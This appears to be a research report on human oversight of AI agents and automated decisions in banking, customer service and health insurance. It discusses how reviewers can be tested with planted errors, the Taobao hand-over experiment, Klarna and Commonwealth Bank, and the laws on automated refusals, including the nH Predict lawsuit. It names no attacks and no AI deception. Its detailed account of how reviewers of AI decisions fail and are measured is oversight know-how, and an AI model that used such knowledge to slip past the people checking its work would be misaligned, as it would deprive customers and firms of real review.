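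Checking whether reviewers catch an agent's mistakes requires knowing the right answer, which may never be known. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, gives the example of software that scores recorded job interviews. One measure of success in that example is how well the people hired later perform. This can reveal a bad hire but not a good applicant whom the software wrongly rejected. A bank has the same problem with loans, because it sees which borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid.

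Some cases have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, raises the question of whether a reviewer who checks hiring decisions for fairness must accept the software provider's definition of fairness. If the standard is open to dispute or changes over time, it is hard to prove that automation bias caused a reviewer's mistake. According to the paper, expert testimony seems to be the only viable way to prove it for now.

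Override rates are more useful for comparing reviewers. If a bank assigns cases at random and most reviewers override about 20 proposals in 1,000, a reviewer who overrides only one is probably approving too readily. The Financial Stability Board also advises firms to look into overrides that suggest a wider mismatch between people and agents. Firms could also check whether overrides favour some groups of customers, since participants in the Joint Research Centre's study overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

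Review time can also reveal some failures, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But a ten-minute review isn't necessarily careful, because the employee may have left the screen open while doing something else.

### Ways to improve review

The most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to add test cases with known errors to their normal work. Airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A bank might change the payee in a copy of an old refund proposal and see whether the reviewer notices. The payment system has to block these test refunds, or a missed error would send money to the wrong account.

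If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 90%. At 12 minutes and £8 each, the 50 reviews take ten hours and cost £400. The result helps the bank interpret the override rate. If reviewers find 160 real errors, the agent probably made about 200 if their catch rate is 80%, or about 1,000 if it is 16%.

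This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If staff learn to recognise them, the catch rate will overstate how many real errors they catch. The bank should also include correct proposals that look suspicious, so it can count unnecessary refusals. Telling reviewers their results would give them the feedback that participants in the Joint Research Centre's study said they lacked. This feedback is less certain to improve their reviewing, given the experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds.

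A blind second review can find errors that nobody planted. A second employee decides the case without seeing the agent's proposal or the first employee's decision, and a senior colleague settles any disagreement. Suppose the first employee finds 16 wrong refunds in a batch, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second employee found 75% of the first's errors. If she found the same share of all errors, the batch would contain 20. Together they found 19, so both would have missed one.

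That estimate is too low if both employees miss the same subtle errors, which is likely if they have had the same training. In Van Terheyden's appeal, another Cigna doctor confirmed the refusal, and only someone outside the company reversed it. This shows why the choice of second reviewer matters, though it is only one case and the review was not blind.

A bank can also ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's. If an employee has written "refuse" and the agent proposes a refund, she can't accept it without noticing that she has changed her mind. The bank can then count how often reviewers switch from a wrong decision to a right one after seeing the agent's, and how often they switch from right to wrong.

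The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that stating general preferences in advance isn't enough. Participants stated which characteristics they preferred in applicants, and saw a table of those preferences, before they made any choices, but the generic AI still changed which applicants they chose. Committing to a decision on a specific applicant before seeing the AI's recommendation might protect reviewers better, but it takes longer because they have to work through the whole case themselves. If that takes 12 minutes and checking a finished proposal takes three, 500 cases a day need 100 hours of work instead of 25. A bank could reserve this method for large losses and a random sample of other cases.

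It may also do harm where the agent is better than the reviewer. Someone who has committed to a wrong answer may defend it. The research that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed suggests that people already overrule good systems too often. Comparing final decisions with known outcomes in the random sample would show which effect is larger.

Pay and targets affect reviewers' incentive to disagree. The Financial Stability Board recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight, but this advice is untested. At Cigna, a monthly scorecard on speed gave doctors a reason not to open a file, although the company says they had no incentive to refuse claims.

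Paying reviewers for good results doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned more if they chose better applicants, but they still ignored advice that would have raised their earnings. A bonus for each override would be worse, since reviewers could earn it by refusing correct proposals. If a bank links pay to review, it should count both missed errors and unnecessary refusals, and give staff enough time per case to avoid both.

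### Is a nominal review worth keeping?

Some reviews remain a formality even after such changes, because staff have no time or nothing to add. They may still be worth keeping, because a named employee who approved a payment can answer questions about it later, and a dishonest colleague can't send the money alone. Pan similarly argues that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit even when people rarely intervene.

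Requiring a person's approval can also give customers some protection when the firm ignores the requirement. Courthouse News reports that the judge in the Cigna case let patients' legal claims proceed in light of Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was necessary. Without it, the patients would have had a weaker basis for saying that the company broke its promise.

On the other hand, a nominal review can mislead the customer. Van Terheyden's letter carried a doctor's signature, which would normally suggest that a doctor had considered his case. A nominal review can also mislead managers into giving an agent more authority because they believe somebody checks its work. And it can leave an employee to take the blame for a decision she had no real chance to examine.

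A firm can hold someone accountable without having a person sign off on every case. Under the Financial Stability Board's draft, firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. A bank could make the head of card disputes answerable for all refunds that its agent issues alone, and record openly that no person reviewed them. It could then use the time saved to review the riskiest cases properly. The Board's final guidance calls more intensive human oversight critical in such cases, according to CNA. For a refused loan or claim, this arrangement may not be enough, because the law may require a person to take a real part in the decision.

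## What happens to customers when an agent hands over to a person?

When an AI agent hands over a conversation, the employee takes on a customer who has already spent time with it, perhaps without making progress. The best evidence on what happens to these customers comes from online shopping, not finance. It suggests that employees can usually rescue a conversation that is too difficult for the agent, but do much worse once the customer is frustrated.

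### The experiment at Alibaba

In August 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba tested a customer service agent on Taobao, its online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 647 workers and 680,676 chats. One of the researchers works for Alibaba.

The company randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise the agent, while the other 345 handled all their chats without it. Nobody used the agent in the first half of August, which gave the team a baseline for each worker. From 15 to 31 August, the agent handled the first group's chats about standard questions, which Alibaba calls "eligible" chats. These workers could watch the agent's chats and take over at any time, and they handled all their other chats themselves.

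The agent used a language model to identify the problem, ask the customer questions and apply the company's standard procedures. One monitoring program checked for requests the agent could not handle, and another for signs that the customer was frustrated or doubted the service. Either program could pass the chat to the supervising worker, who then had to finish it.

In one example from the paper, a customer paid 653 but received a refund of only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. A worker took over, found that the customer's refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

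The table shows how chats changed for workers with the agent, compared with the other group. It gives the paper's logarithmic estimates of duration as percentages.

| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within seven days | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3% shorter | No clear change | No clear change |
| Eligible for the agent | 15% shorter | 2.3 points higher, but possibly by chance | 0.41 lower |
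| Not eligible | 2% shorter | No clear change | 0.09 higher |

Customers rated only 17% of chats, but the share was similar in both groups. A fall of 0.41 is substantial when the average rating is 3.57.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had little effect on whether customers came back with the same problem, but for eligible chats the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a slight fall to a rise of about five percentage points. When they analysed the data by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. Some of the unhappy customers may therefore have left with their problem unsolved.

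### Which hand-overs worked

About 65% of the agent's chats ended up with a person. To see how these customers fared, the team matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that workers in the other group had handled from the start. The matching factors included the subject, the customer's first message and the worker's past performance.

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Average rating |
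|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: a program detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation: a program detected frustration or doubt | 9% | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| Human-initiated escalation: the worker took over unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
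| No escalation: the agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

After a technical escalation, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start, and no more likely to come back, but they spent about 20% more time. After an emotional escalation, they spent 50% more time, gave much lower ratings and came back more often.

Ratings fell almost as far when the agent finished alone. These chats were about four times as common as emotional escalations, so they account for roughly two-thirds of the total fall in ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to how the agent communicated, since customers didn't return more often. Some of these customers may also have wanted a person but never sounded annoyed enough to trigger the program.

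### Why late hand-overs did worse

Emotional escalations came later in the conversation than technical ones. Judging by the paper's averages, customers had exchanged very roughly seven rounds of messages with the agent before an emotional escalation and about three before a technical one. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so after three or four rounds.

Workers also seemed to make less effort after an emotional escalation. They took the initiative in 44% of these chats, compared with 58% after a technical escalation, and they asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions. They showed about as much empathy in both cases. A language model scored the workers' messages, and its scores agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 500 chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers made less effort because they thought the conversation could not be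 saved.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Some of the differences are small. For example, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation and 10.0 after a technical one. A frustrated customer may also reply less or leave early, which gives the worker less to respond to.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that every chat in the emotional group had already gone wrong, while the matched chats had only started in a similar way, and many of them probably went well. The fall of 0.93 therefore measures the whole bad experience, and we can't tell how much of the fall a better hand-over would have prevented. A fairer comparison would use chats in which customers became frustrated with a human worker.

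The experiment didn't vary the timing of hand-overs either. The best evidence for acting early comes from the chats that workers took over unprompted. Ratings for these chats fell less than ratings for emotional escalations, but the difference could be due to chance. The nine-point difference in repeat contacts is much harder to explain by chance. However, workers chose which chats to take over and may have picked ones that could still go well. Earlier hand-over is a sensible policy to try, but nobody has shown that it works in this setting.

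Pay may also have discouraged workers from stepping in. They earned the same for an eligible chat whether the agent finished it or they did, so taking over meant more work for no extra money.

### Better service for other customers

The agent also affected chats it wasn't involved in. Workers who supervised it served customers slightly faster in those chats and received ratings 0.09 higher. Workers on Taobao handle about three chats at once, and those with the agent switched away from their other chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to something else.

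This gain was small, but it applied to 94% of all chats, so the average rating didn't fall. If both effects stayed the same size, the average would start to fall once eligible chats made up more than about 18% of the total. The real threshold could be higher, since an agent that handled more chats would also free more of the workers' time. The customers who gained were not the ones who lost, so better answers for some don't make up for leaving others stuck.

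Wang and colleagues discuss an alternative in which some workers only supervise the agent. These workers might notice trouble sooner, but they could lose touch with ordinary customer problems and would spend their days with customers the agent had annoyed. The firm might also lose the gain in other chats. The experiment didn't test this arrangement.

A bank can draw only limited conclusions from the experiment because the workers were remote gig workers paid per chat, the agent dates from May 2024, and fewer than 10% of chats were eligible. A current agent would probably solve more problems alone, but might then hand over only the hardest ones. The stakes were also lower than with a frozen account or a refused claim, although nearly three-quarters of the chats the agent finished alone were about payments.

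The handover was easier for Taobao's customers than for many bank customers in one respect, because the worker who took over was already assigned to the chat and had been able to watch it. A bank customer may have to queue for someone who has never seen her case.

### Borrowers who heard from a machine first

An experiment in consumer lending suggests that a bad start can have lasting effects even if a person soon takes over. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that phones borrowers who miss a payment. Its automated caller was older and simpler than an AI agent. It followed a script, spoke in an obviously synthetic voice and sorted replies into seven categories. If a borrower shouted or complained about the calls, the software couldn't classify the reply and moved to its closing words.

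The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to an automated caller through the fifth day after a missed payment and to human callers from the sixth, and others to human callers throughout. By day 5, the automated caller had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers had. After people took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had started with the automated caller were also one to two points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments.

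Choi and colleagues think borrowers feel less bound by a promise to a machine than by one to a person. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay if the caller was automated than if it was a person. Human callers also phoned more often, which explains part of the initial gap.

Repayment measures the lender's success rather than the customer's. A borrower who resists a pushy caller may be keeping money she needs for rent. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that early contact with a machine can change how customers treat a firm than it does that such contact harms them.

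Some people may prefer a machine for an embarrassing conversation. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) compared reactions to human and AI debt collectors among 3,514 people in eleven European countries. Participants read a script of a call, and those who read about an AI collector felt less judged, according to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a German debt collection company, and reading a script is quite different from owing money. Still, the result is a reason for banks to offer customers a person without requiring them to speak to one.

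### Klarna's return to human staff

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. This was two-thirds of its customer service chats and, Klarna said, the work of 700 full-time staff. Fortune (2024) reported that the company expected a gain of $40 million.

Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied with its AI assistant as with human staff. According to the announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

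These figures don't come from a controlled comparison. If the assistant took the easy questions, its chats would be shorter and lead to fewer repeat enquiries even if it answered no better than a person. Customers with easy questions should also be easier to please, so equal satisfaction could mean the assistant served them worse than staff would have. On Taobao, where the team did compare similar chats, ratings fell. Klarna's headline figures also leave out how customers fared after the assistant passed them to staff.

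In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg News that the company was recruiting so that customers could always speak to a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* reports that he said cost had weighed too heavily in the company's decisions and that focusing on it too much could lead to "lower quality". CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* quotes him as saying it was critical to be clear with customers that "there will be always a human if you want".

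Many headlines called this a retreat from AI, but Siemiatkowski said that Klarna was giving AI more customer service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. The two accounts are compatible. CX Dive reports that Klarna wanted AI to answer the easy questions and people, some recruited from among its customers, to provide what he called a "VIP experience". Customers could already choose a live agent when the assistant launched, according to Direct Selling News. The change in 2025 therefore seems to have been about the quality and availability of human help, which Klarna had never removed altogether.

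CX Foundation (2026) reports that Klarna had deleted its 2024 press release by February 2026. Siemiatkowski now said that nobody at Klarna had lost a job, because the company had cut back on outsourcing and not replaced people who left. He also said that AI would not fully replace human customer service. This position is more modest than Klarna's in 2024, but most customers still meet the AI first.

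The term "VIP" raises the question of which customers will get to speak to a person. ITPro's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski might be calming his tone on AI replacement*, an opinion piece, raises the concern that human service could become a premium option. That would be a particular problem for a lender, because customers who can't make their payments may most need to speak to a person and be least able to pay for it.

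### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how much work automation would remove. In July 2025, it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that sorts incoming calls. A spokesman said the bank's investment in AI was "making it easier and faster for customers to get help", according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025).

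Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) expected its bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week. Instead, calls increased and managers had to arrange overtime, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the Finance Sector Union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, where the bank conceded that workloads had risen.

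On 21 August 2025, the bank reversed the cuts. In a statement quoted by the Cootamundra Herald, it said that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that this error meant the jobs were not redundant. It apologised to the employees and said it "should have been more thorough". iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* reports that staff could keep their roles, move to other jobs or leave voluntarily.

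The case is good evidence of a planning mistake but weaker evidence about the bot, because the reports don't establish why calls increased. The bot may have failed to resolve problems, so customers rang again, or customers may have had more problems that month for unrelated reasons. A bank could find out by counting how many callers ring back within a week of speaking to the bot.

The bank still uses automation. According to CommBank, its messaging assistant, Ceba, could help with more than 200 tasks at the end of 2025 and connect customers to an employee if needed. By May 2026, the bank counted most self-service messaging conversations as resolved within that channel, but this doesn't show whether the voice bot now reduces calls by as much as the bank had expected.

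### What customers told the US regulator in 2023

Some of these problems are older than AI agents. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, reviewed complaints about bank chatbots, many of which still followed simple rules. Its report *Chatbots in consumer finance* estimates that 37% of the US population used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and the ten largest banks all had one.

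Customers described "doom loops", in which the chatbot repeated unhelpful answers and offered no way to reach a person. One customer couldn't pay a credit card bill on the day it was due and expected a late fee. Another received a debt collection notice for money they said they didn't owe. The chatbot kept telling them to log in, but they had no account.

When a third customer asked to dispute a transaction through a bank's chat service, the agent said to expect a temporary credit within 48 hours. A week later, the bank had not opened the dispute. A second agent promised to open it but gave no case number, and two days later the customer was explaining the problem to a third agent. It isn't clear whether these agents were chatbots or people following scripts, but it made little difference to the customer.

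Complaints show how things go wrong but not how often, because satisfied customers rarely write to a regulator. The CFPB also stated that the report imposed no obligations on banks. The report is useful mainly as a record of what happens when a firm automates the first contact but makes the second hard to reach. Current agents understand far more than the chatbots of 2023, but a better language model doesn't help a customer who lacks the login she needs.

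The CFPB also explained that competition may not solve the problem, because customers usually discover how hard it is to reach a person only after something has gone wrong, when changing banks doesn't help. Some customers never chose the company, for instance when a lender passes their mortgage to another firm to administer.

### Designing a better hand-over

The Taobao results suggest that a bank should escalate before a customer sounds angry. The general escalation rule leaves out the downside of waiting during a conversation. Useful early signs include asking the same question twice, rejecting an answer or correcting the agent. If the customer with the disputed £180 payment writes "that's not what I asked" for a second time, the agent should offer to transfer her to a person.

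Handing chats over earlier may add less work for staff than it seems. Of every 1,000 chats the agent handled on Taobao, about 86 ended in an emotional escalation. Those customers reached a worker anyway, so an earlier hand-over would mostly have changed the timing. The extra work would come from false alarms. If an early trigger also caught a tenth of the 350 chats that the agent finished alone, workers would have 35 more to handle. Some of that extra work might be worthwhile, since ratings were low in those chats too.

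The hand-over record should go with the customer, so that the employee can begin by saying what she already knows and what she will do next, and the customer can correct any mistakes. But a complete record isn't enough, since emotional escalations on Taobao went badly even though the workers could see the whole chat.

Targets can discourage staff from taking over a chat, just as they can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an AI agent. A bank that pays or ranks staff by the number of chats they finish could credit them for hand-overs and judge difficult cases separately.

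A customer should be able to reach a person by asking once, in her own words. The option should be visible from the start and work without a login, even if the employee must then check her identity before discussing the account. When nobody is available, the agent can offer a call at a stated time and keep the case open until someone has called. For urgent matters such as ongoing fraud, the bank needs staff who can answer immediately.

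Letting customers ask for a person will send more cases to staff, including some questions the agent could have answered. The agent can offer to try first, as long as it accepts a refusal. A firm that finds this too expensive should look at why customers ask for a person before making that option harder to find.

Firms often measure these systems by containment, the share of conversations that end without a handover to a person. CX Foundation warns that service suffers when this measure becomes the goal. Customers count as contained even if they give up or close the chat and drive to a branch. A bank can get a more accurate picture by tracking how many customers who asked for a person reached one, how long they waited, and how many contacted the bank again about the same problem within a week, through any channel. It should report these figures separately for customers in financial difficulty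 and those who write in a second language, because a good average can hide poor service to these groups.

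## Which decisions does the law reserve for a person?

Few laws forbid a bank or insurer to let software make decisions. Most give the customer rights after the decision, such as the right to a reason or to put their case to an employee. The main exception is American health insurance, where some refusals must be made by a clinician. The table shows the general rules for an adverse decision, meaning one that goes against the customer.

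| Decision | Law | May an agent decide alone? | What the customer is entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a consumer loan, EU | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Only under an exception | A person's intervention, and a chance to give her view and contest the decision |
| Refusing a consumer loan, UK | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Usually, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records | Much the same as in the EU |
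| Refusing a consumer loan, US | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes | The specific reasons |
| Refusing treatment as medically unnecessary, California | SB 1120 | No | A decision by a licensed clinician |
| Refusing care as medically unnecessary, US Medicare Advantage plans | Federal Medicare regulations | No | Review by a physician or other suitable professional |

### Refusing a loan in the European Union

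Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. But lenders often buy a credit score from another company and then decide on the application themselves, which raises the question of whether the lender or the scoring system made the decision.

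The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its business customers made the actual decisions.

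The Court required a decision that was based solely on automated processing and had a legal or similarly significant effect. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The effect was significant enough because, as the German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score itself counted as a decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

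The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because lenders generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Under this ruling, Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the customer never objects. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if a law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has given explicit consent. The National Law Review reports that the Court left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception. The German court already had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

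SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another. If a bank's own agent instead recommends refusing a loan and a loan officer confirms it, the bank would argue that the officer's involvement takes the decision outside Article 22. The ruling doesn't settle this, but its reasoning depends on what determines the outcome, so the officer's signature alone would be a weak defence.

The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly". If the officers approve 5 of every 1,000 applications that the agent recommends refusing, the agent seems to be deciding. If they approve 200 after phoning applicants and checking their income, the bank has a much better case that the officers are deciding. The bank would need evidence of those checks, since the override rate alone is ambiguous.

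A bank that relies on the contract exception or on consent must still let a refused applicant reach a person, give her view and contest the decision. This review comes after the refusal, so a person may never look at the case of an applicant who doesn't ask. It is also unclear how broadly the contract exception applies. An online lender that promises an answer in seconds can argue that automation is necessary for its product, but the lender itself chose to offer that speed.

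The limits are tighter for health and other sensitive data, which an automated decision may use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Safeguards are required in either case. These limits matter more to a life insurer than to Allianz's pet insurance business, because a dog's medical record is not health data about its owner.

The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 on a case concerning Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims a trade secret, as SCHUFA had, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against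 her rights.

Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a person also took part. She can ask for an explanation, give her own view and have the lender review its assessment and decision. Consumers should therefore have less need to prove that a loan officer's review was a formality.

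### Refusing a loan in Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles. Under these, a firm may generally make significant decisions by automated means if it provides safeguards, whereas the EU prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. Britain keeps the stricter approach for decisions that use sensitive data.

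The British safeguards are close to the European ones. The firm must tell the customer about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British bank could let an agent refuse an ordinary loan application without first showing that automating the decision was necessary for the contract, but it would still need staff who could reopen the case.

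The new articles also clarify that a decision counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what is meaningful. An employee who approves whatever appears on her screen would probably not be meaningfully involved.

Which decisions count as "significant" is less clear. Refusing a mortgage surely does. If an agent refuses to refund the disputed £180 card payment, the bank might argue that the sum is too small to count, but the customer could reply that the refusal denied her money she was legally entitled to.

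In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, do not require a person to make the credit decision. They generally give a lender 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them.

The reasons a lender gives must describe the factors it actually considered. Regulation B rules out general statements such as "you did not meet our internal standards" or "your score was too low". An agent's explanation of its choice may not meet this requirement, so a lender would be safer taking the reasons from the rules or scoring model that determined the outcome.

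A lender should also record its reasons for refusing credit when it makes the decision, because the refreshed credit model in Han's experiment gave an explanation that didn't account for the earlier refusal. In another of Han's studies, a system made perfectly reproducible credit decisions after losing the ability to tell applicants apart. A lender using such a system could give applicants consistent reasons that had little to do with their circumstances.

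American law entitles a person who is refused a loan to a specific reason. The European rules also give her access to someone with the authority to reconsider the decision, though no right to a different answer. These rights protect against different mistakes. If the lender refused her because its records still show a loan she has repaid, the reason lets her spot the error. If it refused her because of a gap in her income during cancer treatment, the record is correct, and she needs someone who can take the illness into account.

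### Refusing medical treatment

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from using software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may decide whether treatment is medically necessary, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

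The Act also requires a tool to base its result on the individual patient's clinical information, not only on data about a group of patients. Insurers must apply their tools fairly, review how they perform, and let state regulators inspect them.

The wording of California's law covers artificial intelligence, algorithms and "other software" tools, so an insurer gains little by arguing, as Cigna does about PxDx, that its program is simple code matching. If a refusal rests on medical necessity, the relevant questions are who decided and what that person considered. ProPublica found in Cigna's records that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, which would be very hard to reconcile with California's requirement.

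Later state laws set the limit in different places.

| State | Main restriction on refusals based on medical necessity |
|---|---|
| Texas | The reviewing firm may not use an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly" |
| Nebraska | Artificial intelligence may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Arizona | A medical director must review each refusal individually, using independent judgement |

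Suppose software reports that a request for knee surgery fails a clinical guideline, and a doctor reads the patient's file and denies the request. In Nebraska this seems lawful, since the software was not the sole basis for the denial. Texas allows automated systems for administrative support, but the insurer would need to show that the software's finding did not form part of the decision. In Arizona, legality would depend on how the doctor reached her conclusion. If she had not opened the file, that would be strong evidence against the insurer.

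The Texas rule looks the strictest but may be the hardest to enforce. A doctor who has seen the software's conclusion can't easily prove that it didn't influence her. An insurer could hide the conclusion until she has decided, but then the software saves less of her time.

These laws generally don't apply to health plans that large employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those. They also don't cover motor or home insurance. A Californian insurer could let an AI agent refuse a home insurance claim for spoiled food without breaching SB 1120, although the state's insurance code would still require a prompt and reasonable explanation.

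### The dispute over nH Predict

US federal rules require a physician or another suitable professional to review any refusal of coverage on medical grounds before a Medicare Advantage plan issues it. These private plans provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest provider of such plans, is about whether its doctors made these decisions themselves or only completed a process that a forecasting tool had started.

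The tool, nH Predict, comes from the company's subsidiary naviHealth and is a prediction system, not an AI agent. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care she should need after leaving hospital, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article on HEALTH CARE un-covered, a site critical of the industry.

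The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days and then refused further coverage. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover his care after the refusal and that someone appealed on his behalf, but it denies liability.

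#### What each side says

The plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth promised its members a review by medical staff but used nH Predict instead. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) says that members overpaid because a policy without the promised review was worth less than its price.

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), only doctors can refuse care. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, "may approve—but may not deny" it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. The company says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

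UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to plan for patients' discharge and to help set the dates when they review whether a stay should continue. It says the coordinators remain responsible for those dates and use their clinical judgement.

A tool that influences the review date can affect how much care a patient receives, even if no doctor ever sees the forecast. A patient whose first review falls on day 14 can lose her cover that day. If the review falls on day 30, she has at least 16 more days before anyone asks a doctor whether to stop paying. But a sensible schedule also has to reflect how quickly patients recover.

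The plaintiffs' case would be stronger if staff were under pressure to follow the forecasts. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. If the plaintiffs prove that the target applied to each patient's stay, the forecast would be hard to describe as just a planning aid. If the target applied only to the average across thousands of patients, coordinators could have met it while departing widely from individual forecasts.

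#### What the "90% error rate" means

The complaint in the nH Predict case alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, so these figures don't show that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time, as reports of the case often say.

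As at Cigna, the patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who did not, so the overall error rate may be well below 90%. The figure is still a serious warning, because a competent review process should not have nine in ten appealed decisions overturned.

According to the same article, Medicare Advantage insurers together refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. The 12% covers all insurers and many kinds of treatment, so it doesn't contradict the 0.2% alleged for UnitedHealth.

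The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the nH Predict tool in 2019. Because naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time as the tool, we can't tell which of them caused the rise.

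#### Where the case stands

In February 2025, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth followed its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025) adds that the court excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's appeals process.

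In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also hand over policies going back to 2017, along with documents about the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff involved and the work of its internal AI Review Board. It does not have to disclose the source code, data or rules. The court left the central question, whether the tool decides coverage, for a later stage.

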